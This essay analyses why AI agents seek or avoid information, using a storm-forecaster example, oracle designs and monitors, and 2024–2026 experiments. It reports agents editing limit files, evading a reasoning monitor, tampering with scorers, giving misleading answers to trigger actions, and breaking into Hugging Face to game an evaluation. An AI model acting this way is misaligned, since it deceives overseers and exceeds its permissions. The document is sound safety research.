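In his example, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. A small bet wins or loses $1, while a large one wins $2 or loses $10. If she can't see the first toss, she can do no better than 0. If she sees it land heads, the chance of heads on the second toss rises to two thirds, and a small bet on heads is worth a third of a dollar. But she thinks there is a chance ε that she will overreact and make the large bet, which by her present probabilities is worth −$2. Looking is then worth

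(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε

which is below zero if ε is more than 1/7. (Neth has Ann become 90 per cent sure of heads when she overreacts. At exactly that figure the two bets tie, so she needs to be slightly surer.)

The forecaster might similarly fear that any picture of the sky will panic it into covering the crop. It expects 70 if it doesn't look. Looking through the leaves gives it an expected 74.2 if it stays calm and 60 if it panics, so it should decline to look if the chance of panic is above about 30 per cent. A clear view raises the figure for staying calm to 83.4, so it should then look unless the chance of panic is above about 57 per cent. If the chance is between about 30 and 57 per cent, it would refuse to look through the leaves but still have reason to fell the tree to clear its view.

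When information can't improve an agent's choice, any chance that the agent will respond badly to it is reason enough to turn it down. If covering yields 20 units, for example, the view from the blocked camera is worth nothing to a forecaster that responds well, and a forecaster that covered after every warning would lose 12.6 units by looking.

Neth considers such doubt realistic for artificial agents. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact updating in Bayesian networks, a common way to represent probabilities, is NP-hard, which means no fast general method for it is known. A practical system will therefore approximate, and a sufficiently advanced one will probably know that it does. Neth points out that any nonzero chance of a wrong update makes it right to refuse information in *some* decision, but this doesn't show how often such decisions arise. In the storm example with covering at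 60, a 5 per cent chance that the forecaster panics would reduce the gain from the blocked camera from 4.20 units to 3.49.

Neth also uses this doubt to explain ordinary behaviour. Teachers grade papers without names because they might give too much weight to a student's earlier marks. People avoid manipulative acquaintances who say only true things because they don't trust themselves to respond well to truths chosen to influence them.

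### When others know what the agent knows

Other people may change what they offer an agent once they know it is informed. The information is then no longer free in Good's sense, because it changes the agent's options as well as its beliefs.

In 1971, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a case in which early information prevents people from insuring each other. Suppose a storm will ruin the crop of exactly one of two farmers, and each is equally likely to be the victim. The ruined crop yields 0 and the other yields 100. Each farmer's utility is the square root of what they end up with, so without insurance each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. If they agree to share the surviving crop, each is sure of 50 units, which has a utility of about 7.1. But if an accurate public forecast arrives before they sign the agreement, the lucky farmer has no reason to sign. Each farmer's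 expected utility, judged before the forecast, is then 5 again, about 2.1 lower than with the agreement, and the forecast saves no crops to make up for the loss. If the forecast arrived after they had signed, it would do no harm.

A farmer who could see the forecast secretly would do much better. They would sign only if their own crop was going to fail, and would expect 0.5 × 7.1 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.5. So each farmer would like to be the only one to see the forecast, although both would pay to stop its publication.

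Ignorance can also work as a commitment. Suppose the forecaster's farm and a neighbouring farm share a ditch that needs clearing, and either farm can do the work. The numbers below show each farm's gain after subtracting its effort.

| | Farm leaves the ditch | Farm clears the ditch |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour clears the ditch | Neighbour 1, farm 5 | Neighbour 6, farm 2 |
| Neighbour leaves the ditch | Neighbour 0, farm 0 | Neighbour 5, farm 1 |

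If the farm can't see what the neighbour has done, the neighbour gains 1 by clearing the ditch, whatever the farm does. The farm can work this out, so it leaves the ditch alone and gets 5. Now suppose the farm can see the ditch before it decides, and the neighbour knows this. The neighbour can leave the ditch uncleared, because the farm will notice and clear it to get 1 rather than 0. The neighbour then gets 5 and the farm gets 1. The farm is 4 units worse off when it can see the ditch, because the neighbour can exploit its response.

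If the tree that blocks the western sky also hides the ditch, the forecaster gains 9.2 from a clear view of the weather and loses 4 from a clear view of the ditch. It still has reason to fell the tree if the felling itself reduces its payoff by less than 5.2. But a camera that the neighbour didn't know about would give it the full 9.2. An agent in a strategic setting can therefore have a reason to hide what it sees, which makes its information gathering harder for others to notice and control.

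### What is left of the incentive

These cases show that the general argument needs a condition on how the agent makes decisions, as well as on what it wants. The argument's second step is that better predictions lead to choices the agent expects to score higher. For any utility function, this step can fail if the agent doubts that it will update its beliefs correctly or uses a decision rule other than maximising expected utility. Tarsney's prediction about random agents needs the same condition, because it assumes that they maximise expected utility.

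Even so, few of the cases remove the incentive altogether. The forecaster that doesn't know whether its camera's labels are swapped refuses to look at the reading without checking the labels. If it could do both, it would know the weather exactly and expect 88, so it has reason to inspect the camera first. The cautious forecaster and the one that fears panic both refuse a poor view but want a better one. The incentive does disappear for a forecaster that can't check its labels, or for one whose chance of panic is above about 57 per cent even with a clear view.

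In several of these cases, the agent refuses information because it expects to respond to it in a way it now rejects. If the agent could bind itself to a plan, looking could not hurt it, because it could plan to look and then do what it would have done anyway. An agent that can modify itself might be able to do this, and would then have reason to change the decision rule that makes the information harmful instead of avoiding the information. In the damp-air example, the ability to commit to a plan is worth 4.2 units to the forecaster, as much as the blocked camera normally adds. John's case is different, because he pays for good news and has no later choice to protect.

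Designing the forecaster to turn down free information would be an unreliable way to stop it from felling trees, since the cautious version would pay more to fell this one. It could also lead an agent to avoid information that its designers want it to have, such as how much the neighbour values the shade. A referee suggested to Neth that if agents with unusual decision rules are risky, perhaps nobody should build them. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but replies that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and might want an AI that acts for them to share those preferences.

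Neth's main concern is that such an agent might not want to learn its user's preferences, and so might not defer. This concern is weaker than it appears if the user's decisions are reliable, because deferring in the off-switch game is then at least as good as acting or shutting down, whatever the plan is worth to the user. The cautious rule and gamma-maximin both rank deferring at least as high as the alternatives, so neither gives Rob a reason to bypass Alice. If Rob thinks Alice's utility from the booking is between −10 and 90 and squares its probabilities, it values booking outright at 23.3 and asking first at 24.3. Asking gains about 1 unit, twice as much as under expected utility. Rob's doubt about its own updating doesn't matter either, because Alice makes the choice. Rob could still refuse to ask if Alice's answer might mislead it, or if it would hear the answer and then decide for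 itself.

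## A forecaster that may only answer questions

This kind of behaviour may seem easy to control. A better view has only limited value to the agent, so a moderate penalty should outweigh it. Designers who want more certainty could build a system that only answers questions and leaves all action to people.

### How the limit grows with time and scale

In the storm example, the expected yield with the blocked camera is 74.2 units a night. Perfect information would raise it to 88, so no camera or software can add more than 13.8 units to a night's expected yield. If clearing the tree means giving up 500 units, a forecaster that counts only tonight's crop will leave the tree standing.

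But the forecaster takes the loss from clearing the tree only once and gains 9.2 units every night afterwards. The gains total 496.8 units over 54 nights and 506 over 55, so a forecaster that counts 55 nights or more will clear the tree.

Many formal agents have no fixed last night and instead discount each later night by a further factor γ, so the gains add up to

9.2 × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 9.2 / (1 − γ)

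The forecaster declines at γ = 0.98, where the total is 460, and accepts at γ = 0.99, where the total is 920. The gains also grow with the number of crops that depend on the forecast.

| What the forecaster counts | Gain from clearing the tree | Gain from perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| One night | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| 55 nights | 506 | 759 |
| All nights, γ = 0.98 | 460 | 690 |
| All nights, γ = 0.99 | 920 | 1,380 |
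| All nights, γ = 0.99, 100 farms | 92,000 | 138,000 |

The forecaster would not improve this forecast by any method that required it to give up more than the figure in the last column. Designers can calculate this limit without listing the methods. But it applies only to what the forecaster gives up, so it doesn't limit how much the neighbour might lose.

Designers could protect the neighbour with a penalty for side effects, which lowers the forecaster's utility when it changes something outside its task. With γ = 0.99 and one farm, a penalty of just over 420 keeps the tree standing, because clearing it adds 920 to the forecaster's utility and subtracts 500. The penalty has to exceed 91,500 if the same camera later serves 100 farms, and 919,500 if γ also rises to 0.999.

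A penalty that recurs every night the tree is missing grows with the horizon, as the gain does. The neighbour's loss of 15 units a night is such a penalty, and it outweighs one farm's gain of 9.2 a night at any horizon. But it doesn't increase when the nightly gain does. Three farms together gain 27.6 units a night, 12.6 more than the neighbour loses, and the surplus offsets the 500 in 40 nights. Felling the tree may then be the right result if the penalty represents the neighbour's actual loss, but the penalty has failed if the designers meant it as a prohibition.

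They could make the penalty enormous, but then they would have to define side effects exactly. A huge penalty for every physical change on the farm would also stop the forecaster from covering the crop, while one for only cutting down trees would still let it put the camera on the neighbour's roof.

### Answers that nobody reads

A system that only answers questions, known as an oracle, can't cut anything down. The farmer asks it for the chance of a storm and then decides about the cover. Suppose its designers penalise it by the squared error, (F − o)², where o is the probability it gives and F is 1 if a storm comes and 0 if not. The oracle then does best by reporting its true estimate, which makes this a proper scoring rule.

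The expected squared error is 0.181 with the blocked camera and 0.084 with the clear one, so the oracle would still do better with the tree gone. Its incentive is broader than the original forecaster's, because when a covered crop yields 20, a clear view can't improve the harvest but still makes the oracle's estimates more accurate. The oracle can no longer fell the tree itself, but it can still affect the farm through its answers.

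In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which such a system (an "oracle") is so capable that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and escaping would earn it the highest possible reward. They propose two designs that should be safe even then.

The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. The designers hide a small share of its answers at random. When they hide one, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before people see the answer. Since the oracle can't tell beforehand which answers will stay hidden, it answers every question as if nobody will read its answer.

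Persuading the farmer to cut down the tree would earn this oracle nothing, so the design closes that route to a better view. But a better view would still make the hidden answers more accurate, so if the oracle could also steer the camera, it would have as much reason to do so as before. It would also have reason to tamper with the automatic judge, which Armstrong and O'Rourke assume it can't do. People can reopen the first route if they respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle may foresee this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

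The design works only for questions that the automatic system can check. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden. The answer also describes a world in which nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke show the effect with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 invented companies. When people can read a prediction, the company makes 70 per cent of the profit it would otherwise make, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. For a company that would make 6 if the prediction stayed hidden, the trained network predicts 6, but the company makes 7.8 when people read the prediction.

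An answer can be wrong in this way and still be useful. Suppose the farmer, who leaves the crop uncovered unless warned, asks the oracle how much it will yield tonight. If the clear camera shows a storm, the oracle predicts 20.6. The farmer reads this, covers the crop and gets 60.

### Short answers and short horizons

The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, must choose from a list of answers that its designers consider safe, such as "cover" and "leave open". Neither answer lets it argue against the tree. But people read every answer, and a series of answers can cause harm even if each one is harmless by itself.

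Suppose the oracle's reward is the yield, and the farmer will fell the tree the morning after a storm ruins an open crop. Tonight the blocked camera shows a storm warning, which means a 50 per cent chance of a storm. "Cover" yields 60. "Leave open" yields 50 on average, but if the storm comes, the farmer will fell the tree. With 20 nights to go after tonight, a clear view is worth about 87 units more than a blocked one, allowing for the chance that an honest mistake would get the tree felled later anyway. "Leave open" is therefore worth 50 + 0.5 × 87, or about 93, compared with 60 for "Cover", so the oracle has reason to give the misleading answer.

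Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the oracle to count only the reward for its next answer. An oracle that counts only tonight's reward compares 60 with 50 and answers "cover". Armstrong and O'Rourke give a similar warning about using several oracles at once. Designers who trust answers of up to 5 bits (32 possibilities) might ask two oracles for half each of a 10-bit answer. The halves could be dangerous together even if each is safe alone, so the designers have to check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. These restrictions make the oracle safer, but they let it convey very little at a time.

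In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider it quite likely that an oracle can be safe only if its objective covers just the current question. They think this condition may be close to sufficient for safety. Ordinary training may produce such an oracle by default, but they know of no way to make that more likely.

This restriction still allows any action that brings a benefit before the current question is settled. An oracle rewarded by tonight's yield would still clear the view before answering if it could do so for less than 9.2 units. A single question can also have a long horizon, such as how much the farm will yield over the whole season. An oracle that counts only the current question has no reason to accept a worse answer today to learn something useful for tomorrow, so people have to arrange that learning themselves.

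### Ignoring the effects of an answer

Rubi and Johannes would prefer a "consequence-blind" oracle, one that ignores any connection between its prediction and the world it predicts. Such an oracle would have no incentive to manipulate anyone through its answers, over any horizon. Training one is difficult because historical records contain no cases in which the oracle's own prediction changed the outcome. An oracle that ignores its influence and one that would exploit it can therefore make the same predictions on every record, so training can't distinguish them.

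A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only for hidden answers, which trains it to predict as though nobody will read what it says, but this can fail when there is more than one oracle. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as though its own answer will stay hidden, but takes into account that people will read the other's.

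Two oracles can together arrive at a self-fulfilling prediction even though each ignores its own influence. Suppose that, of the invented companies, the one that would make 6 without any prediction responds to either oracle's figure by the same rule. If one oracle predicts 6, the other should predict 7.8. The first should then predict 8.88, the second 9.53, and so on towards 10.5. At that figure both predictions are correct, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

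The oracles could instead predict a world in which nobody can build an oracle. That would prevent the loop, but Rubi and Johannes know of no way to train oracles to do this. The predictions would also be less useful because such a world differs so much from the real one. For example, people could learn little from them about how to regulate AI.

### Why a predictor need not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that is meant to have no goals. One part generates theories of cause and effect that could explain a fixed set of data. The other uses these theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Each question has a single correct probability given the data and the starting assumptions. Training changes only the system's internal parameters, and the system keeps no memory from one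 question to the next.

Suppose a farm has records of 1,000 nights, with the weather and the pictures that the camera took through the leaves. Training adjusts a program's parameters to explain those records as well as possible. The program's score on the old pictures doesn't depend on whether its future answers would get the tree felled. The program may correctly predict that a clear view would raise the camera's accuracy to 90 per cent, but nothing in the system uses that prediction to choose an action. The core argument fails at its first step, because a pure predictor doesn't choose its outputs for their effects.

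This depends on what training rewards. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI that maximised its long-term accuracy might succeed by making the world more predictable.

People who choose between systems can unintentionally bring the incentive back. Suppose the farmer tries ten versions of the program for a season each, intending to keep the most accurate. Nine are right 70 per cent of the time. The tenth happens to express so much doubt about its pictures that the farmer fells the tree, and it is right 90 per cent of the time from then on, so the farmer keeps it. If this happens repeatedly, the farmer will end up with programs that are good at getting trees felled.

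Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, forbid this kind of selection as well as direct rewards for results. Designers may add what happened after deployment to the data for a later training run, but they may not use it to choose between versions. The paper also bounds the probability that training will produce a dangerous predictor by accident:

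P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

When the possible predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and C to be small because training gives no direct signal in favour of such errors. Both expectations rest on argument rather than measurement. The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

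In the 2025 Scientist AI proposal, the system can suggest the experiments that would most reduce its uncertainty, but people decide whether to run them. If the farmer asks how to find out whether the leaves or the lens cause the bad forecasts, the system might well suggest felling the tree. The farmer can then consider the neighbour before doing so. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a system might propose tampering with the source of the information, and suggest that the question exclude such plans.

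A user could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with some goal would do and having another program carry out the answers. Even when nobody does this, the restrictions make the system less useful, because it can't build on an earlier answer unless someone includes it in the next question, and it has to wait for people to run its experiments.

### When several answers would come true

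A predictor with no goals may still have to choose between answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, so a confident answer will bring in money and effort. An answer p is self-consistent if

P(success | the oracle answers p) = p

In Heitzig's example, answers of 10, 80 and 90 per cent would each be correct once the oracle had announced them, so the facts don't determine which one it should give.

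If the oracle's reward depended on squared error, its expected error would be p × (1 − p), where p is the forecast probability of success. That is 0.16 at 80 per cent and 0.09 at both 10 and 90. The oracle would therefore avoid 80 and be indifferent between 10, where the founder would probably fail, and 90, where she would probably succeed. If the lowest self-consistent answer were 5 per cent instead of 10, the expected error there would be 0.0475, and the oracle would choose that answer, becoming more accurate without learning anything new about the startup.

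A counterfactual oracle avoids this choice by predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer. Heitzig objects that this assumption is false once the founder has read the answer, so the prediction is about the wrong world. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the predictor estimates what each announcement would lead to, and a separate program chooses among the self-consistent ones. The program follows criteria that people have written in advance and can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted harm. Someone still has to decide which criteria to use.

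Heitzig proposes instead that the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule. The rule starts with the probability that would result if the oracle refused to answer, then adds the probability that would result if it announced that value. It keeps adding the result of announcing each part of the growing set until nothing new appears. With some care about limits, this produces the smallest set that contains exactly the results of announcing its own parts. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that such a set exists.

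In the example, the founder has a 40 per cent chance of success if the oracle refuses to answer. Announcing 40 per cent would lower her chance to 31, announcing 31 would lower it to about 23, and so on down towards 10. Suppose the oracle may report only intervals, and announcing an interval always leads to a chance of success that announcing some single value within it would also produce. The oracle then reports "10 to 40 per cent".

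This range leaves out 80 and 90 per cent, because the founder would not reach them by starting from 40 and asking repeatedly. A variant of the rule that includes every self-consistent value gives 10 to 90 per cent. Both variants take the choice of answer away from the oracle, but the designers still have to choose a variant, and the founder's investors might react differently to each. She would also learn very little from the wider range. For a question like the chance of a storm, where the answer can't affect the outcome, both variants give a single number.

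### Why users may want an agent instead

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which finds and displays the best route but doesn't drive the car. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, quotes this argument at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and replies that people will prefer systems that act.

One reason is speed. If a person's checks take half the time of each decision, making everything else instantaneous will only double the speed. As the rest of the system gets faster, its owner has more to gain by removing the person.

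The other reason is that a system can predict better if it chooses its own data and computations. Suppose storms follow whenever the clouds are thicker than some threshold, and the forecaster has 1,000 stored pictures, sorted by thickness, without a record of the weather that followed. If the farmer looks up the weather for random pictures, finding the threshold exactly could take hundreds of look-ups. A forecaster that chooses the pictures can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time, so it needs only 10.

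Branwen adds a general argument that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always refrain from acting and so do whatever a tool does. This resembles Good's proof, in which an agent that looks can always ignore what it sees. Branwen's argument has conditions too. The agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon to make exploration worthwhile. The argument also compares agents and tools only by how well they do the task, so harm to a neighbour doesn't count.

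Pressure to remove the restrictions can therefore come from outside the system. Over a season of 30 nights, a competitor whose system is allowed to clear its own view expects 276 units more than a farmer whose oracle has to see through leaves. The farmer may let the oracle act to keep up, even if the oracle has no incentive to ask for this. *Tools want to become agents* makes a related point about tools that draw up plans. The best plan makes good use of everything the owner has, including the tool, so it may involve using the tool as an agent.

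The argument about data is more limited than it seems, because many of Branwen's examples are choices inside the computer, such as which part of a picture to examine, which stored examples to learn from, or how long to compute. A forecaster that chooses among 1,000 stored pictures can improve a great deal without being able to reach the tree. Branwen also cites AlphaGo, a Go program that learned from human games and then reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Those later games were simulated, so they didn't require action in the outside world either. Designers can allow such choices and still leave experiments to people. They would lose some accuracy where the missing evidence exists only outside the computer, as when a tree blocks the view.

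The economic argument is harder to answer. Bengio and colleagues themselves note that the leading AI companies are increasingly focused on building agents. Branwen concedes that agents can be harder to build and more expensive to train, and that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow their adoption. He still expects the pressure to build them to remain. A promise by one farmer to protect the neighbours' trees would not remove the competitor's advantage, but a rule covering every farm would. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that technical measures need support from legislation and international treaties.

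They also propose using Scientist AI to check agents that other people build. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. On the farm, an agent could propose felling the tree, and a predictor with no stake in the view would estimate what the neighbour would lose. The predictor would have to be at least as capable as the agent, and its designers would have to include the loss of shade among the harms it checks for.

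## Language-model agents that seek information or change themselves

Only experiments can show whether existing systems behave as the core argument predicts. Most of these experiments use language-model agents, which combine a language model (a program trained to predict text) with software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. Unlike the forecaster, these agents have no written utility function. People give them instructions, and researchers have to infer anything else about their aims from their behaviour.

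### A setting that nobody mentions

Fronsdal and Lindner (2024), in *MISR*, built an early set of tests for instrumental self-reasoning, or working out facts about oneself because they help with a task. The agent gets a task and a command line on an isolated computer. In one test, it has to solve arithmetic problems in limited time, but a simulated delay makes its responses too slow. A file on the computer controls the delay, so the agent can finish in time if it first finds and edits that file. In another test, a file limits how many messages the agent may send.

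Fronsdal and Lindner varied two kinds of hints, one about the need for a change and one about how to make it. The table gives the share of ten attempts in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, changed the delay in the arithmetic test.

| Hint that a change would help | Strong hint about how | Weak hint about how | No hint about how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| Weak | 80% | 0% | 0% |
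| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When explicitly told to change the setting, the same model did so every time. It could therefore make the change, but without hints it never inferred that it should. The incentive was large, because the agent could not finish in time without the edit, and the edit took almost no effort.

In the set's knowledge-seeking tests, the agent either searches for answers to given questions about the computer or explores freely after learning that questions will follow. Without hints, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rates on six directed searches ranged from 30 to 90 per cent. But these prompts ask for information outright, so they don't test whether an agent would look for it as a step towards something else. The tests with the hidden file come closer to testing the core argument.

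The agents' standing instructions told them to consider possible limitations and roadblocks before each action, so all these results measure what the agents can do when encouraged. Careful instructions of this kind improved performance by 5 to 20 per cent, depending on the task. No model passed the hardest versions, even when Fronsdal and Lindner counted only the best of ten attempts. The models are now two years old, so the zeros in the table are weak evidence about current models.

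Fronsdal and Lindner also tried to stop self-modification by having a weaker model read the agent's written reasoning. This monitor missed only 1.7 per cent of the cases in which the agent reasoned about changing itself. But when the agent was made to act without writing any reasoning, which left the monitor nothing to read, the agent kept 40 to 60 per cent of its unmonitored performance.

### Questions that agents don't ask

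Asking the user is often the easiest way for an agent to get missing information, but current agents seldom do it. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) analyses 5,000 queries that people put to a commercial AI assistant. More than half lacked critical information, but the models asked for clarification in fewer than 11 per cent of those cases, and larger models were not clearly better. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that agents tend to make up missing details instead of asking for them.

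*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent. No other model asked in more than 5 per cent. Of the 609 questions the agents asked across all tasks, only 24 per cent were about something the user had left out, while 53 per cent were about something the user had already said and 23 per cent were unrelated to any requirement.

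The answers to agents' questions were sometimes worth little, which could justify asking rarely. On the information tasks, agents that asked about an omitted requirement then met it in only 10 of 33 cases. When one agent asked which year the user meant, the simulated users said 2025 or 2026, although the website had data for 2024.

*Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) examines whether agents ask about a user's standing rules, which they can learn now and apply to later tasks. Giving agents the rules raised their accuracy on those tasks by 62.1 to 76.6 percentage points, but the eight agents seldom learned them by asking. A short horizon could explain this, since an agent that considers only the current task gains nothing from a rule it will need only later. However, the agents still learned few rules when the experimenters prompted or forced them to ask, so they probably also had trouble working out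 what to ask.

Training is another likely cause. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) argues that language models mainly learn to answer questions, not to judge when they need to ask one. It proposes rewarding models during training for questions that reduce uncertainty. A model trained this way may ask more questions, but out of habit, and like the knowledge-seeking agent, it could value answers that change no decision. *The Curious Language Model* (2025) leaves the model unchanged and adds a procedure that weighs the expected information from each possible query against its cost. The resulting agent does calculate whether a query is worthwhile, but only because its designers added that procedure.

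Agents also explore too little when there is nobody to ask. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of a reward, so it has to try each one often enough to find the best. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models without an explicit instruction to explore often settle early on a worse option. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, studied a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. They found that the models represent uncertainty and the choice in earlier layers than they represent how useful an element would be for later discoveries, and suggest that this leads to premature decisions. Language models do better when the options have meaningful descriptions. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*,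 found that the models can help explore a large set of such options by suggesting good candidates.

Some agents gather plenty of information but gain little from it. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could forecast the results of 250 language-model training runs. The models answered either from a prompt alone or as agents that could open files, run code and, in one version, search the literature. Working as an agent cost about 2 to 18 times as much. It raised Claude Opus 5's skill score by at most 0.11, on one of three types of question, and did not help GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting these agents' searches would therefore overstate how much the information was worth to them.

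### Programs that rewrite themselves

In experiments on self-modification, researchers usually tell the system to modify itself. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted new versions, tried them out in test conversations, and then adopted one or declared that it had finished. Depending on the run, Stroganov told the model to make itself better, to make itself happier, or to do whatever it liked. Most of the 54 runs had a limit of 20 versions.

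Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped by themselves in all 18 of their runs, after an average of about three versions. GPT-4o stopped in one run out of nine. Stroganov let another of its runs continue to version 101, and GPT-4o still did not stop. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 72 per cent of its drafts and held about 14 test conversations per version, while GPT-4o rejected 4 per cent and held about 3. During the 101-version run, GPT-4o described one new version as a "remarkable evolution", although it had mostly changed adjectives and section labels, for example replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded".

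An agent that calculated the value of each change would stop when it no longer expected a gain. The Claude models' behaviour fits this better than GPT-4o's, though a trained preference for short prompts or for finishing quickly could produce the same result. Models also stopped more often when they had no assigned goal (15 of 18 runs) than when they were instructed to improve themselves (7 of 18).

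Newer models can also misjudge an improvement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an attempt to have Claude Fable 5 improve the software around a research agent, using records of the agent's earlier failures. The paper reports that the model gave too much weight to a single example and made broad changes that did not seem to address the main problems. The forecaster's trial avoided relying on a single example by using 100 stored pictures. With one picture, the standard error would have been 30 percentage points instead of 3.

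Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before it changes itself, but the program in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) relies on test results. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which use a language model to write and edit software. In each round it selects some of them as parents, has each one edit its own code, and tests the new versions on programming problems. It adds successful versions to the archive and discards the rest. Because it keeps many versions, not just the best, a change that gains little by itself can still lead to a better version.

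The program's reported score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of bugs from real software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The changes affected only the code around the language model.

These gains don't show that an agent chose to improve itself. Each agent edits its code because the program instructs it to. The program also selects the parents and the versions to keep, using rules that the designers fixed so that the agents could not change them. An agent with no stake in its own future performance could produce the same gains if it was good at editing code. As with the farmer's ten programs, selection can still produce systems that are good at improving themselves, so the result isn't harmless just because no agent chose it.

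*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two later systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This measure credits improvements several steps ahead, much as a longer horizon would. But people still start these processes and choose the scores. To find out whether an agent would improve itself for its own reasons, researchers would have to give it an ordinary task and leave the option available without mentioning it, as Fronsdal and Lindner did.

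### Motive in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored their work.

This finding fits the core argument, because an agent that wants a high score has reason to learn how the scoring works, whatever the tasks are. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents also spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats. So they had a use for what they learned and were probably not gathering it for its own sake.

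The investigators had to infer the motive afterwards from what the agents did and wrote, which may not reveal what caused their behaviour. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Alternatively, if training had often rewarded the agents for satisfying automatic scorers, they might have formed a habit of studying any scorer they met, which could produce similar transcripts. The incident also has no comparison case in which understanding the scorer was useless.

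Hugging Face suffered the same break-in under either explanation, but the two explanations predict different behaviour elsewhere. An agent that calculated the value of information would stop investigating the scorer if knowing more about it couldn't raise the agent's score, while one that acted from habit would continue.

### Changing only what the information is worth

An experiment can distinguish between the two explanations by changing only the value of the information. Suppose researchers have a language-model agent make the decisions in the storm example and let it clear the tree for one night's view in exchange for 5 units. They keep the camera, the weather and the wording the same, and change only the yield of a covered crop.

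| Yield of a covered crop | Value of clearing the tree | An agent that calculates | An agent that always seeks a better view | An agent that never thinks of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | Leaves the tree | Clears it | Leaves the tree |
| 60 | 9.2 | Clears it | Clears it | Leaves the tree |
| 90 | 3.6 | Leaves the tree | Clears it | Leaves the tree |

The last case tests a simpler explanation, that the agent makes more effort whenever there is more to harvest. Such an agent would clear the tree at 90 as well as at 60, although the view is worth less at 90. Researchers could then lower the price to 2 units. At that price, an agent that calculates the view's value would also clear the tree at 90, but still not at 20.

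*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used this method to study shortcuts. Ten models worked on seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving money from another team's budget. In two conditions where the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it in 17 of 210 runs when it helped with the task and in 1 of 210 when it didn't. When the rules forbade the shortcut, models took it in 4 of 210 runs if the official procedure worked and in 37 of 210 if it was blocked. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference.

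The agents' behaviour therefore depended on what the shortcut would achieve. However, none of the seven tasks is about gathering information, and such behaviour occurred in only 86 of 1,680 runs. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accounted for none. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a model's goals, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

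In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) apply a similar method to information. Their agents prepare 43 plans, such as delivery routes and staff schedules, without some facts that only a simulated human operator can supply. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The first must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan, and the second by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change it. Tang and colleagues call a fact like the second one a twin.

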